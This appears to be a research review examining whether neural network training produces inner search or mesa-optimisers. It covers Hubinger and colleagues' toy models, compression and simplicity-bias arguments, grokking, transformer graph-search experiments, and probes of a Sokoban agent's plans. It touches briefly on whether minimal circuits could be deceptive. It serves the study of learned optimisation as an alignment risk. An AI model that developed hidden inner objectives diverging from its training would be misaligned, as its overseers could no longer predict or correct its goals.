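The paper measures optimisation power in bits, each of which halves the space of options. It assumes that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them by searching when a situation comes up.

Suppose that an environment contains $N$ different tasks, and that each needs a completely different policy, or way of acting. The model has three other quantities:

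- $P$ is the optimisation power available to training, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits that the network's own search contributes to each task.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of an $x$-bit search.

After paying for the search, training has $P - f(x)$ bits left for tuning heuristics. No heuristic serves two tasks, so training has to divide these bits among all $N$. The search does not have to be divided, because the network runs it afresh on whichever task it faces. Each task therefore receives $(P - f(x))/N$ bits from training and the full $x$ from the search. The model assumes that training settles on the value of $x$ that gives the largest total:

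$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

As $N$ grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero but $x$ does not. One more bit of search adds a whole bit to every task and takes away only $f'(x)/N$ bits from each, so it is worth adding whenever $f'(x) < N$.

Whether to have a search at all is a separate comparison, since the first bit of search may take a lot of training to produce. Without a search, each task gets $P/N$ bits. A search beats this when $x > f(x)/N$, which means that the number of tasks exceeds $f(x)/x$, the average amount of training needed per bit of search. This condition does not depend on $P$. In this model, more varied tasks can therefore make a search worth having, while a longer training run can only make it possible to build one that needs a lot of training.

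### The model with numbers

Hubinger and colleagues give no figures, but as an invented example, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $N = 100$. With no search, each task gets 100 bits.

Now suppose that any search takes 2,000 bits to set up and another 20 for each bit of strength, so that $f(x) = 2{,}000 + 20x$, and that the network has only enough computation for $x = 50$. A search of full strength takes 3,000 bits, which leaves 7,000 for heuristics, or 70 per task. Adding the 50 from search gives a total of 120. With a weaker search the total is $80 + 0.8x$, which exceeds the 100 from heuristics alone only when $x$ is above 25.

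With ten tasks instead of a hundred, training can give each task 1,000 bits without a search. With a search, the total is $800 - x$, so search never helps, and a stronger search lowers the total further.

As search gets stronger, $f(x)$ may also grow faster than this. If $f(x) = 2{,}000 + x^2$, the best total for a hundred tasks is 105, so search helps only slightly. If $f(x) = 2{,}000 + 2x^2$, the best total is 92.5, at $x = 25$, and the network does better without search.

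| Cost of an $x$-bit search | Tasks | Bits per task without search | Best total with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2{,}000 + 20x$ | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| $2{,}000 + 20x$ | 10 | 1,000 | Just under 800 |
| $2{,}000 + x^2$ | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| $2{,}000 + 2x^2$ | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| $2{,}000 + 2x^2$ | 1,000 | 10 | 53 |

The fixed cost represents the difficulty of finding a search, and the rising cost represents the difficulty of scaling it up. Either can cancel the search's advantage. If the fixed cost in the top row were 4,000 instead of 2,000, the total would be 100 and the search would give no advantage. The steeper rising cost has a similar effect in the fourth row, but the last row shows that enough variety can make even that search worthwhile. As the number of tasks grows, the network gets worse at each one, but much faster without a search.

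### How much the model assumes

The most important assumption is that $f$ does not depend on $N$, so a search of a given strength is as hard to produce for ten tasks as for a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues justify this on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they concede that the difficulty won't be completely independent of the environment.

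This seems too generous to search. A route planner needs information about what counts as a wall and where each move leads, and a planner for many kinds of task needs such information for each kind. Suppose that each task adds 30 bits to what the search requires in the first example. With a hundred tasks, the search then gives 90 bits per task, which is worse than plain heuristics. If each task added more than 50 bits, the most that search can contribute per task, no amount of variety would make search better than heuristics.

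Two of the paper's footnotes describe limits on the search. Training cannot use more than it has, so $P - f(x)$ must be at least zero, and $x$ has a maximum because a trained network can do only a limited amount of computation. Once the search reaches that maximum, more variety in the tasks cannot make it stronger.

The paper also notes that $N$ is hard to count. The levels of a game might share all their large features and differ only in random details, or they might fall into two families with little in common. In practice, tasks overlap. A rule such as "don't walk into walls" helps in every maze, so training doesn't have to divide its effort as thinly as it does in the model, and the effective $N$ may be much smaller than the number of situations. The model also counts a bit of search as equal to a bit of training, but a search based on bad predictions of what actions will do will narrow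 the options down to the wrong ones. Finally, the model assumes that training picks the best $x$, which gradient descent may be unable to reach.

The model is still useful because its central comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures. Work done in training has to cover every situation in advance, while work done when a situation arises only has to cover that situation. Hubinger and colleagues apply this to evolution. A plant's policies must be simple because natural selection has to fit them to a wide range of surroundings, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out a complicated response from what it senses at the time.

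*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that people who want to avoid mesa-optimisers could train many separate systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything. This might not help if a narrow task involves people. People plan, so a network that predicts them well may need to be able to reason about plans, and it could use the same ability to make plans of its own.

### What networks do as tasks multiply

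Experiments on small networks give some evidence about the effect of variety. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a hidden rule from examples. Each rule was a list of eight numbers that turned an input into an output, with some random noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output in turn. The researchers counted each rule as one task and varied the number of rules in training.

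One ideal strategy, the memoriser, keeps a list of all the training rules, weights each by how well it fits the examples, and averages their predictions. The other, the generaliser, uses ridge regression, a standard formula that computes a rule directly from the examples, even if that rule never appeared in training. When there were few rules, more training favoured the memoriser. Above a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules (16,384 and 32,768), more training moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memoriser gets the lowest possible training loss. The network could then handle rules that were not in its training data.

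So variety rewarded a general method over a stored list. Whether it rewarded search depends on how search is defined. Ridge regression is a formula, much like Gauss-Jordan elimination, and doesn't try candidates. Memorising, by contrast, scores a set of options against the evidence. If the networks computed their answers in the way these formulas suggest, variety led them away from comparing candidates. In the toy model, inner search is the only alternative to tuned heuristics, but this experiment found another, ridge regression.

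It is odd that the network should give up a lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They write the log-odds that a network memorises after $t$ steps of training as

$$\gamma t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K,$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memoriser's training loss is, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex the memoriser is. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy, then adjusted it with a fitted exponent. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are also fitted. A memoriser has to store every task, so $\Delta K$ grows with variety. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows as training goes on, and with few or moderately many tasks it eventually outweighs the complexity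 term, so the network switches to memorising.

With only those three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely across three kinds of task. It also fitted the less expected result that wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised. Larger networks may therefore need more varied training than small ones to learn a general method, which partly counters the usual expectation that scale favours generality.

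These researchers disagree about what happens when the training tasks are very varied. Wurgaft and colleagues still saw a slow drift towards memorising, contrary to the 2023 result. However, their formula allows the switch to take arbitrarily long if memorising and the general solution give nearly the same answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that above a critical level of variety, a network settles on the general solution and never memorises.

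It is also not certain why the threshold exists. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that the parts of a small transformer that memorised and the parts that generalised were largely independent, and that the threshold followed from a scaling law for memorisation. The threshold therefore seems to depend more on how quickly the network learns each method than on the more obvious explanation, that it runs out of room to memorise.

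### A long route and a short program

The 2019 paper's other main argument applies even when the training tasks vary little. If training has to produce a program that prints a path through one long, complicated maze, the program could either store every turn or contain a general method for finding paths and apply it to the maze. For a long enough maze, the general method is shorter.

In a hypothetical maze, a route past 10,000 junctions, each offering left or right, takes 10,000 bits to store. A simple path-finding program might take, say, 3,000 bits, and would be no larger if the maze were ten times longer. In a maze with only 100 junctions, the stored route would be far shorter than the program.

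If training favours short programs, it might produce a mesa-optimiser that can solve any maze, even if the training used only one. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser as a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because the weights need to encode only how to search for good actions, not the actions themselves. They expect compression to favour mesa-optimisers most where the details vary a lot but the overall structure stays the same, as in chess or Go. A network that has to learn random labels gains nothing from a mesa-optimiser, because the labels have no structure to compress.

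The argument depends on training having a simplicity bias, and the paper gives several reasons to expect one. Programmers may penalise large weights or make parts of the network share the same weights. A network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently to score well. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty. In a passage quoted in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that we can probably rule out a collection of responses triggered by different situations, to the extent that it is much less compact than a search with a simple objective.

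### The cost of running a search

Vendrov wrote that essay to dispute this, and objects to the measure of simplicity it relies on. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, doesn't account for how long the program runs. A program that finishes in a millisecond and one that runs until the end of the universe can be equally simple. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful.

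People who write programs favour short ones because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Deep learning, as Vendrov describes it, instead adjusts the parameters of a limited computation to get the best approximate answer. The limits might be 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search has to fit within those limits, and any computation or memory it uses is unavailable for better heuristics. The best program under these limits may well be a diffuse collection of heuristics that no programmer would have written.

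In the maze example, the path-finding program is short but has to explore the maze, while the stored route needs no search. A network with many weights and few layers can easily store the route but may not have enough layers to explore the maze. This seems the strongest objection to the compression argument, because present-day networks have many weights but a fixed number of steps in each forward pass.

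Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2019. They say that a penalty on running time would favour working out heuristics during training over leaving that work to the network. They expect penalties on program length to favour mesa-optimisers and penalties on time to disfavour them. They also conjecture, speculatively, that neither the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a mesa-optimiser. Memory relaxes the limit, because a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can spread a search over many steps. A language model that writes out its working and reads it back can do the same.

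Hubinger then argued against part of that conjecture in a follow-up essay, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Suppose every task has the form "classify this image, given these training examples". A lookup table might be the smallest solution for a few of them, but it grows with every task added, whereas a learning algorithm does not. With enough tasks, the smallest circuit would have to contain a process that searches for a good policy and then runs it. Task variety would therefore favour search even under a penalty on size.

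A commenter replied that a circuit with the right heuristics built in would be faster still. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the direct program, but the fastest solution need not be one that people know how to write. Hubinger gave the counterexample of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine anything much faster than following the slope downhill. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail if the inputs were unlimited, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster. Their underlying disagreement was about how much exploitable structure a typical task has.

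### Mazes, genomes and steam engines

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with little such structure. If an agent has to solve mazes laid out at random, there may be no shortcuts to learn, so search may need little or no more compute than the alternatives. A preference for simple programs could then lead the agent to learn an inner search. The compute-budget objection is consistent with the toy model here, because random mazes come close to meeting the assumption that every task needs its own policy.

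The other exception concerns humans. A genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build, so evolution is under much heavier pressure to compress than gradient descent is. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the human genome at about $10^9$ bits and estimate that listing the connections in the cortex would take at least $10^{15}$ bits. The genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of every connection.

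They imitated this by having a small network generate the weights of a larger one. Even when the small network was 322 times smaller, the larger one recognised 94% of handwritten digits with no further training, compared with about 98% after ordinary training. It was less clear whether compression had extracted anything general. Starting from the compressed digit network slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothes, but in a deeper network trained on photographs, transferring the compressed early layers helped with recognising house numbers. These results support the idea that a bottleneck can preserve what matters for a task, but the networks were image classifiers, and nothing suggests that compression made them search.

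If Vendrov is right about the genome, humans are weaker evidence for inner search in neural networks than they appear. A commenter on the essay thought the genome bottleneck mattered less because search is so useful, and argued that no bundle of heuristics could invent a steam engine without long evolutionary trial and error. Vendrov credited human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge. As a counterexample, Vendrov gave AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft at what Vendrov considered a superhuman level, very probably without weighing many possibilities before each action. The commenter suspected, with some reason, that the two meant different things by "search". Wentworth also replied to the essay, but the points in that reply, about heuristics that work across many problems and the recursive structure of search, mainly concern whether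 a search would become general.

### Whether simple behaviours take up more room

Another commenter gave a different defence of the compression argument, based on the fact that many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. If a behaviour needs only a few weights to take particular values, the others can vary freely, so it occupies a larger volume of the space of possible weights. Training starts at a random point and is more likely to end up in a large region than a small one. It would therefore favour behaviours with short descriptions, even though gradient descent never measures the length of a program.

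Vendrov was not persuaded, and thought that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (roughly, ones that need only small weights), which may not have short descriptions. Vendrov's counterexample was a network made of a single square grid of numbers. Some simple behaviours, which give different inputs the same output, each occupy more of the space of possible grids than any particular complicated behaviour. But there are so many complicated behaviours that a random grid almost certainly has one of them, so the pressure towards simplicity in this network is negligible.

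Whether real networks are like that grid is partly an empirical question. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and measured each function's complexity, $K$, by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The probability that a random network computed a particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, while the number of functions of complexity $K$ rises as $2^K$. These two effects nearly cancelled, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function chosen uniformly from all $2^{128}$ would almost always have been complex.

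Drawing the starting weights from a wider range also weakened the bias. Complex functions then dominated, and trained networks made many more mistakes when they had to learn a simple function. This is good evidence, at least for small networks, that the bias is real and strong enough to matter, contrary to what the grid example suggests.

It still falls short of what the compression argument needs. A function counts as simple here if a standard compressor can shrink its outputs, but a very short program can produce outputs that look patternless to any such compressor if it does enough computation. Vendrov mentions Rule 110, a system of cells that update by one tiny rule and behave in extremely complicated ways. Search often produces outputs like this too. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the list of best moves that follows from them is highly irregular. A bias towards regular outputs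 might therefore disfavour the searches that do the most computation.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a trade-off between the length of a model's description and the length of the data's description given that model. They predict that a network will begin with simple shortcuts and adopt more complex features as the training data grow, once those features shorten the description of the data by more than they lengthen the description of the model. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved through the same solutions as an ideal compressor. An inner search might appear in the same way once the data are varied enough to justify the added complexity, much as in the toy model, though description length leaves out the computation needed to run the search. Such accounts also lack a proof connecting the simplicity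 of an individual model to how well it generalises, according to the survey *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

Even if simple behaviours fill more of the space of possible parameter settings, gradient descent may not reach behaviours in proportion to their volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the volume around trained networks and found that it was smaller for networks that generalised badly, as the volume argument predicts. But they doubt the strongest version of the argument, in which training amounts to a random draw from all the settings that fit the data.

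*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with such a draw, using small networks whose weights could take only two values. With 30 handwritten digits to train on, the typical setting that fitted them all recognised 28.5% of new digits in the simplest design, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Volume accounted for more of the result as the data grew, but it did not explain gradient descent's remaining advantage. What training finds therefore depends partly on the path it takes through the weights.

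## Whether gradient descent can find an inner search

Gradient descent can find an algorithm only if a series of small changes to the weights leads to it, with each change roughly an improvement. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. Randomness in training can carry the weights past a small rise in loss, but not across a wide region of worse networks.

Search is hard for gradient descent to find because its parts are of little use separately. A network that searches has to generate options, score them and act on the best. Generating options doesn't improve its choices if it cannot score them, and a scorer is useless without options to score.

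### What half a search is worth

Suppose $g$ measures how well a network generates options and $s$ measures how well it scores them, each from 0 to 1, and the loss is $1 - gs$. The slope of the loss is $-s$ with respect to $g$ and $-g$ with respect to $s$. If $g$ and $s$ both start at exactly zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never builds either part.

Random starting weights would probably give each part some small ability by chance, say 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step then multiplies both abilities by 1.1, so they reach 1 after about 50 steps. If the search has three parts and the loss is 1 minus the product of their abilities, reaching 1 from the same start takes about 1,000 steps. With four parts, it takes about 50,000. For most of that time the loss hardly changes, and then it falls suddenly.

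In that example gradient descent can reach a finished search, though slowly. It may not be able to if the unfinished parts use up weights or computation that the network's heuristics need. Suppose that this adds $0.05(g + s)$ to the loss in the two-part case. A network with a finished search is still much better, with a loss of 0.1 compared with about 1 at the start. But when $g$ and $s$ are both 0.01, increasing either one raises the loss, so gradient descent shrinks both to zero. If both had started at 0.06, it would have completed the search.

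The toy model of task variety leaves this out because it picks the strength of search, $x$, that gives the highest total. In the worked example with a hundred tasks, any search weaker than 25 bits did worse than none, so training that strengthened the search gradually would have to get past 25 bits before the search did better than none.

### Grokking and the handover

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* suggests how training might cross such a gap. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general method. The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorises first because it can do so through small changes that each lower the loss. A general method needs several circuits (small groups of connected weights) to work together, so it takes longer to form.

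Programmers usually add a small penalty on large weights. Once the network gets every training example right, it can improve mainly by reducing this penalty, which favours circuits that handle many cases with small weights. Some of these reductions can happen in stages. For example, there are 144 sums on a twelve-hour clock, but the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so a network that uses this symmetry needs to store only 78. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum reverse-engineered a network after it had grokked such a task and found that it used a discrete Fourier transform, which in effect treats the numbers as rotations.

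The essay applies the same reasoning to an agent that has memorised a complicated policy. An inner search may at first match the policy in only a few straightforward situations. Training hands those situations over to the search if

$$C_{\text{memorised}} > C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{where}},$$

where the terms are the complexity of the memorised policy in those situations, of the search itself, and of a description of where to use it.

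Suppose, with invented numbers, that each memorised situation takes 10 bits, the search takes 600 and the description takes 50. If the search matches the policy in 40 situations, memorising them takes 400 bits and handing them to the search takes 650, so the network keeps its memorised answers. If it matches in 100 situations, memorising them takes 1,000 bits, so the handover saves 350. Once the network contains a search, extending it to 20 more situations requires only a longer description. If that adds 50 bits, it replaces 200 bits of memorised answers. The first handover is therefore the hardest, and the search could spread quickly to other situations after it.

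The weakness of this argument is that, like the toy model, it compares finished networks. While training is building the search, the network has to hold both the memorised answers and an incomplete search, which is more complex than the answers alone. Half of a 600-bit search may not match the policy anywhere. The condition therefore explains why training would keep a search it had found, but not how it would find one. In modular arithmetic, intermediate steps such as ignoring the order of the numbers already reduced complexity, but it is much less clear that a search has similar stages.

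One commenter on the essay doubted that grokking provides a mechanism, because the set-ups that produce it differ materially from the training of large language models. One obvious difference is that grokking experiments typically go through a small training set thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. The commenter thought grokking hinted at a more general pattern, in which simple, general solutions often exist but many components of the network have to line up to produce them. The commenter also cited evidence that these solutions use smaller weights, and that networks often generalise immediately if programmers limit the size of the weights from the start. This suggests that the long delay before generalisation is partly due to how the weights are initialised.

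Grokking is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can build circuits with several interdependent parts. But a network that uses a Fourier transform calculates the answer directly, without comparing options.

### Loops in weights and in genes

The transformer architecture may be a more specific obstacle. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* points out that optimisation algorithms are loops, which produce one candidate after another and evaluate each. Genes can easily give rise to loops, because a cell can use the same gene to make a protein many times and a neuron can fire over and over. A single mutation can therefore add a structure that acts repeatedly. In an ordinary transformer, information passes through each layer only once per forward pass. To evaluate ten ideas one after another in one pass, the network would need ten copies of its evaluator in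 successive layers, and gradient descent would have to build each copy separately.

This also weakens the argument that search is a compressed policy. A programmer can write an evaluator once and put it in a loop, but a network that unrolls the loop needs a copy of the evaluator for each step. If the evaluator takes 500 weights, ten steps take 5,000.

The argument is too strong in places. It treats gradient descent as improving one weight at a time, but gradient descent changes all the weights together, and in the two-part example above each part grows faster as the other improves. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in its input, so it could evaluate ten ideas in parallel with one evaluator. It needs separate copies of the evaluator only when each evaluation depends on the previous one.

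The author stopped writing after finding research in which small transformers seemed to run gradient descent internally. A commenter explained that this could be easy to learn because self-attention, which combines information from different parts of a transformer's input, is already close to a step of gradient descent.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose that the input contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the network must predict $y$ for a new $x$ using a rule $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$ (absorbing a factor of 2), gives the prediction

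$$wx = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x).$$

A simplified form of attention computes this kind of sum. It compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying the two, then adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by its product. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and $\eta = 0.1$, one step predicts 3. A second step predicts 4.5, which is closer to the correct answer of 6.

In this case, part of the algorithm is useful without the rest. A single layer that performs one step of gradient descent halves the error, so training will reinforce it whether or not any other layer does the same, and a second layer can then halve the error again. The commenter allowed that most other optimisation algorithms might still be very hard to find, because they are less similar to what the architecture already does. The essay's author at first thought the argument had been refuted, but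 later decided that it survived. A strange variant of gradient descent in a simplified one-layer transformer, trained on very specific problems, did not show that looping optimisers are easy to find in general.

### Training transformers to search graphs

Several groups have tested this directly by giving networks tasks that require search. In the most thorough early test, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues gave small transformers a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges). The network received the edges as a list in random order, along with a start and a goal, and had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The researchers generated new graphs throughout training, so the network could not succeed by memorising them.

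How well the network learned to search depended heavily on the graphs used in training. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away. A network trained on these did badly when it had to look further ahead, even at distances that occurred in its training. The researchers built a "balanced" set, in which all search distances up to 20 were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. With 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices almost perfectly.

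The researchers found that the network does this by storing, for each vertex, a set of other vertices that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these sets. If vertex 3 is in the set for vertex 1, and vertex 5 is in the set for vertex 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The sets can double in size at each layer. Because the network works on all the vertices at once, it needs no loop over candidates. Even the first merge is useful on graphs where the goal is close.

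So gradient descent can find a kind of search algorithm, but it found this one less reliably as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, varying only the random starting weights. As the maximum rose, the share of networks that learned the task within 236 million examples fell to nearly zero.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they reached a mediocre plateau sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to how much more training it needed to reach the full solution. This goes against the expectation in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* that larger models would grok faster. The researchers acknowledged that far larger networks might behave differently, since theirs were tiny by current standards. But their training rewarded only path-finding, which gave search a much better chance than ordinary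 training on text would.

### When only the whole answer counts

Training on a mix of near and distant goals lets a network learn to search gradually, because a network that can look two edges ahead gets some answers right and can build on that. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed that mix. They used star-shaped graphs, with several branches running out from a centre, and the network had to name the first vertex on the branch that led to the goal, within a single forward pass. In each training run every branch had the same length, so a network that could trace only part of a branch did no better than guessing.

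| Model | Deepest planning found | How |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 3 steps | Training from scratch |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 steps | Further training |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 steps | Further training |
| GPT-4o | 5 steps | Further training |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 steps | Examples in the prompt only |

The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than chance. It then either learned the whole strategy or memorised its training graphs. Adding layers did not help. The larger models solved graphs with more branches, but not graphs with much longer branches.

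Models that had learned on problems of at most five steps beat chance on problems of up to eight, but models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. The network could therefore carry out longer searches than direct training could find. This is the clearest evidence that the difficulty of reaching a solution by gradient descent, and not only the network's capacity, limits what training finds.

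Other research supports this. The original star task can be solved easily by starting at the goal and following its only path back to the centre. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), a transformer can learn this solution after a simple change to its training objective, but ordinary next-word training fails however much data it has. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a more general account based on a task's "globality", roughly how many parts of the input a learner must combine to do better than guessing. Tasks with high globality, such as linking a long chain of syllogisms, cannot be learned efficiently from scratch even when the network could represent the solution.

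Examples that are too hard can also teach the wrong method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to judge which vertices in a 20-vertex graph were connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this perfectly for paths of up to $3^L$ edges, which is nine edges with two layers. In their tests, ordinary two-layer transformers had the same limit.

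The trained networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, which were within their capacity, they almost always made at least one error. They had partly relied on a shortcut, guessing that two vertices were connected if both had many edges. Training on graphs with paths longer than nine edges had encouraged this guess, because the networks could not follow paths that long using the correct method. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training set, the same kind of network learned a method that also worked on the chains.

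Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then backs up to try another. Their proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It assumes a curriculum of carefully chosen training data and a first layer that is already in place, so training has to find only part of the algorithm.

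They also proved that a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges ahead while searching. That is 9 edges with six layers and 129 with ten. This result shows what the weights can represent, but the proof about learning does not extend to these deeper networks.

### What recurrence and memory change

The essay's author acknowledges in a footnote that the objection about loops does not apply to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. One change to an evaluator then improves every round of the loop, much as one mutation can affect every use of a gene. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that recurrent networks were more likely to produce mesa-optimisers.

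Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, compared the two designs on the task of deciding whether one vertex could be reached from another. Both networks trained on paths of one to five edges. The recurrent network, which applied a single block repeatedly, also solved paths of eight edges. An ordinary transformer with four times as many parameters scored 77% on paths of six edges and no better than chance on paths of eight. Chen had restricted the recurrent network so that information could move along only one edge per step, which left less of the algorithm for it to learn.

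Recurrent networks can also learn from surprisingly little data. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), two kinds of recurrent network with 6.8 million parameters learned to find the shortest path through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. They trained on 1,000 mazes, along with rotated and reflected copies, and at their best solved about 94% of new ones.

Reusing weights affects both which algorithm training finds and how easily it finds one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, gave networks a list of shuffles and asked for the combined effect after each one. Ordinary transformers learned to combine shuffles in parallel, while those that reused a block worked through the list in order, a fixed number of places per loop. Training got stuck on the 120 possible shuffles of five objects. The networks succeeded when the researchers taught them to combine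 two shuffles before giving them whole lists, so they had already had the capacity for the solution.

Language models that write out their working also have a loop, but they must still learn what to write. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* finds that giving a model space for working does not by itself overcome the globality barrier, but training it on suitable intermediate steps does. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 updates to their weights. Saparov and colleagues saw a smaller improvement when they trained small transformers to continue a written depth-first search. Three layers were then enough, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

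Rewarding intermediate steps can make a network worse if the reward is for the wrong thing. Chen scored a wider version of the recurrent network on its answer after every step instead of only the last. After a single step, it was right about 65% of the time on paths of 12 edges, even though information from the far end could not yet have arrived, so it had probably learned to guess from features such as the number of edges. Its accuracy on paths of ten edges was no better than chance, compared with 84% for the network scored only at the end. Xu and colleagues' models had learned each step of the method, whereas this network had to give the final answer before it could have worked it out, and guessing was the easiest way to improve.

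## What has been found inside trained networks

The graph experiments rewarded networks almost only for finding paths. Researchers have also looked for search inside networks trained to win games, learn new tasks quickly or predict text. The clearest example so far is a network trained on a box-pushing game.

### Reading and rewriting a Sokoban agent's plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Researchers call such an agent model-free because its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what an action will do. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that runs through its layers three times before each move.

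The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. Bush and colleagues reasoned that if the agent planned, these numbers should record two facts about each square's future. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers tested this with linear probes, which score each answer $k$ by a weighted sum,

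$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers at the square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from examples. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, it has little room to work out a plan for itself. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the agent had already worked out much of this information.

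When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or some other flaw. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, in which an algorithm searches from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet. In one level, the agent formed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box's route to a different target. The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five turns, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

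To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them. Adding $w_k$ to the memory at a square should make the network treat $k$ as the answer there. They made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for an arrow at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same changes using the weights of untrained probes.

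| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that the agent forms them by searching is weaker, because it is mostly examples that the researchers interpreted by eye. Sokoban also rewards planning unusually well, and a memory shaped like the board gives the agent an obvious place to form plans. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a similar agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, and in a non-recurrent network that played Sokoban. They left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

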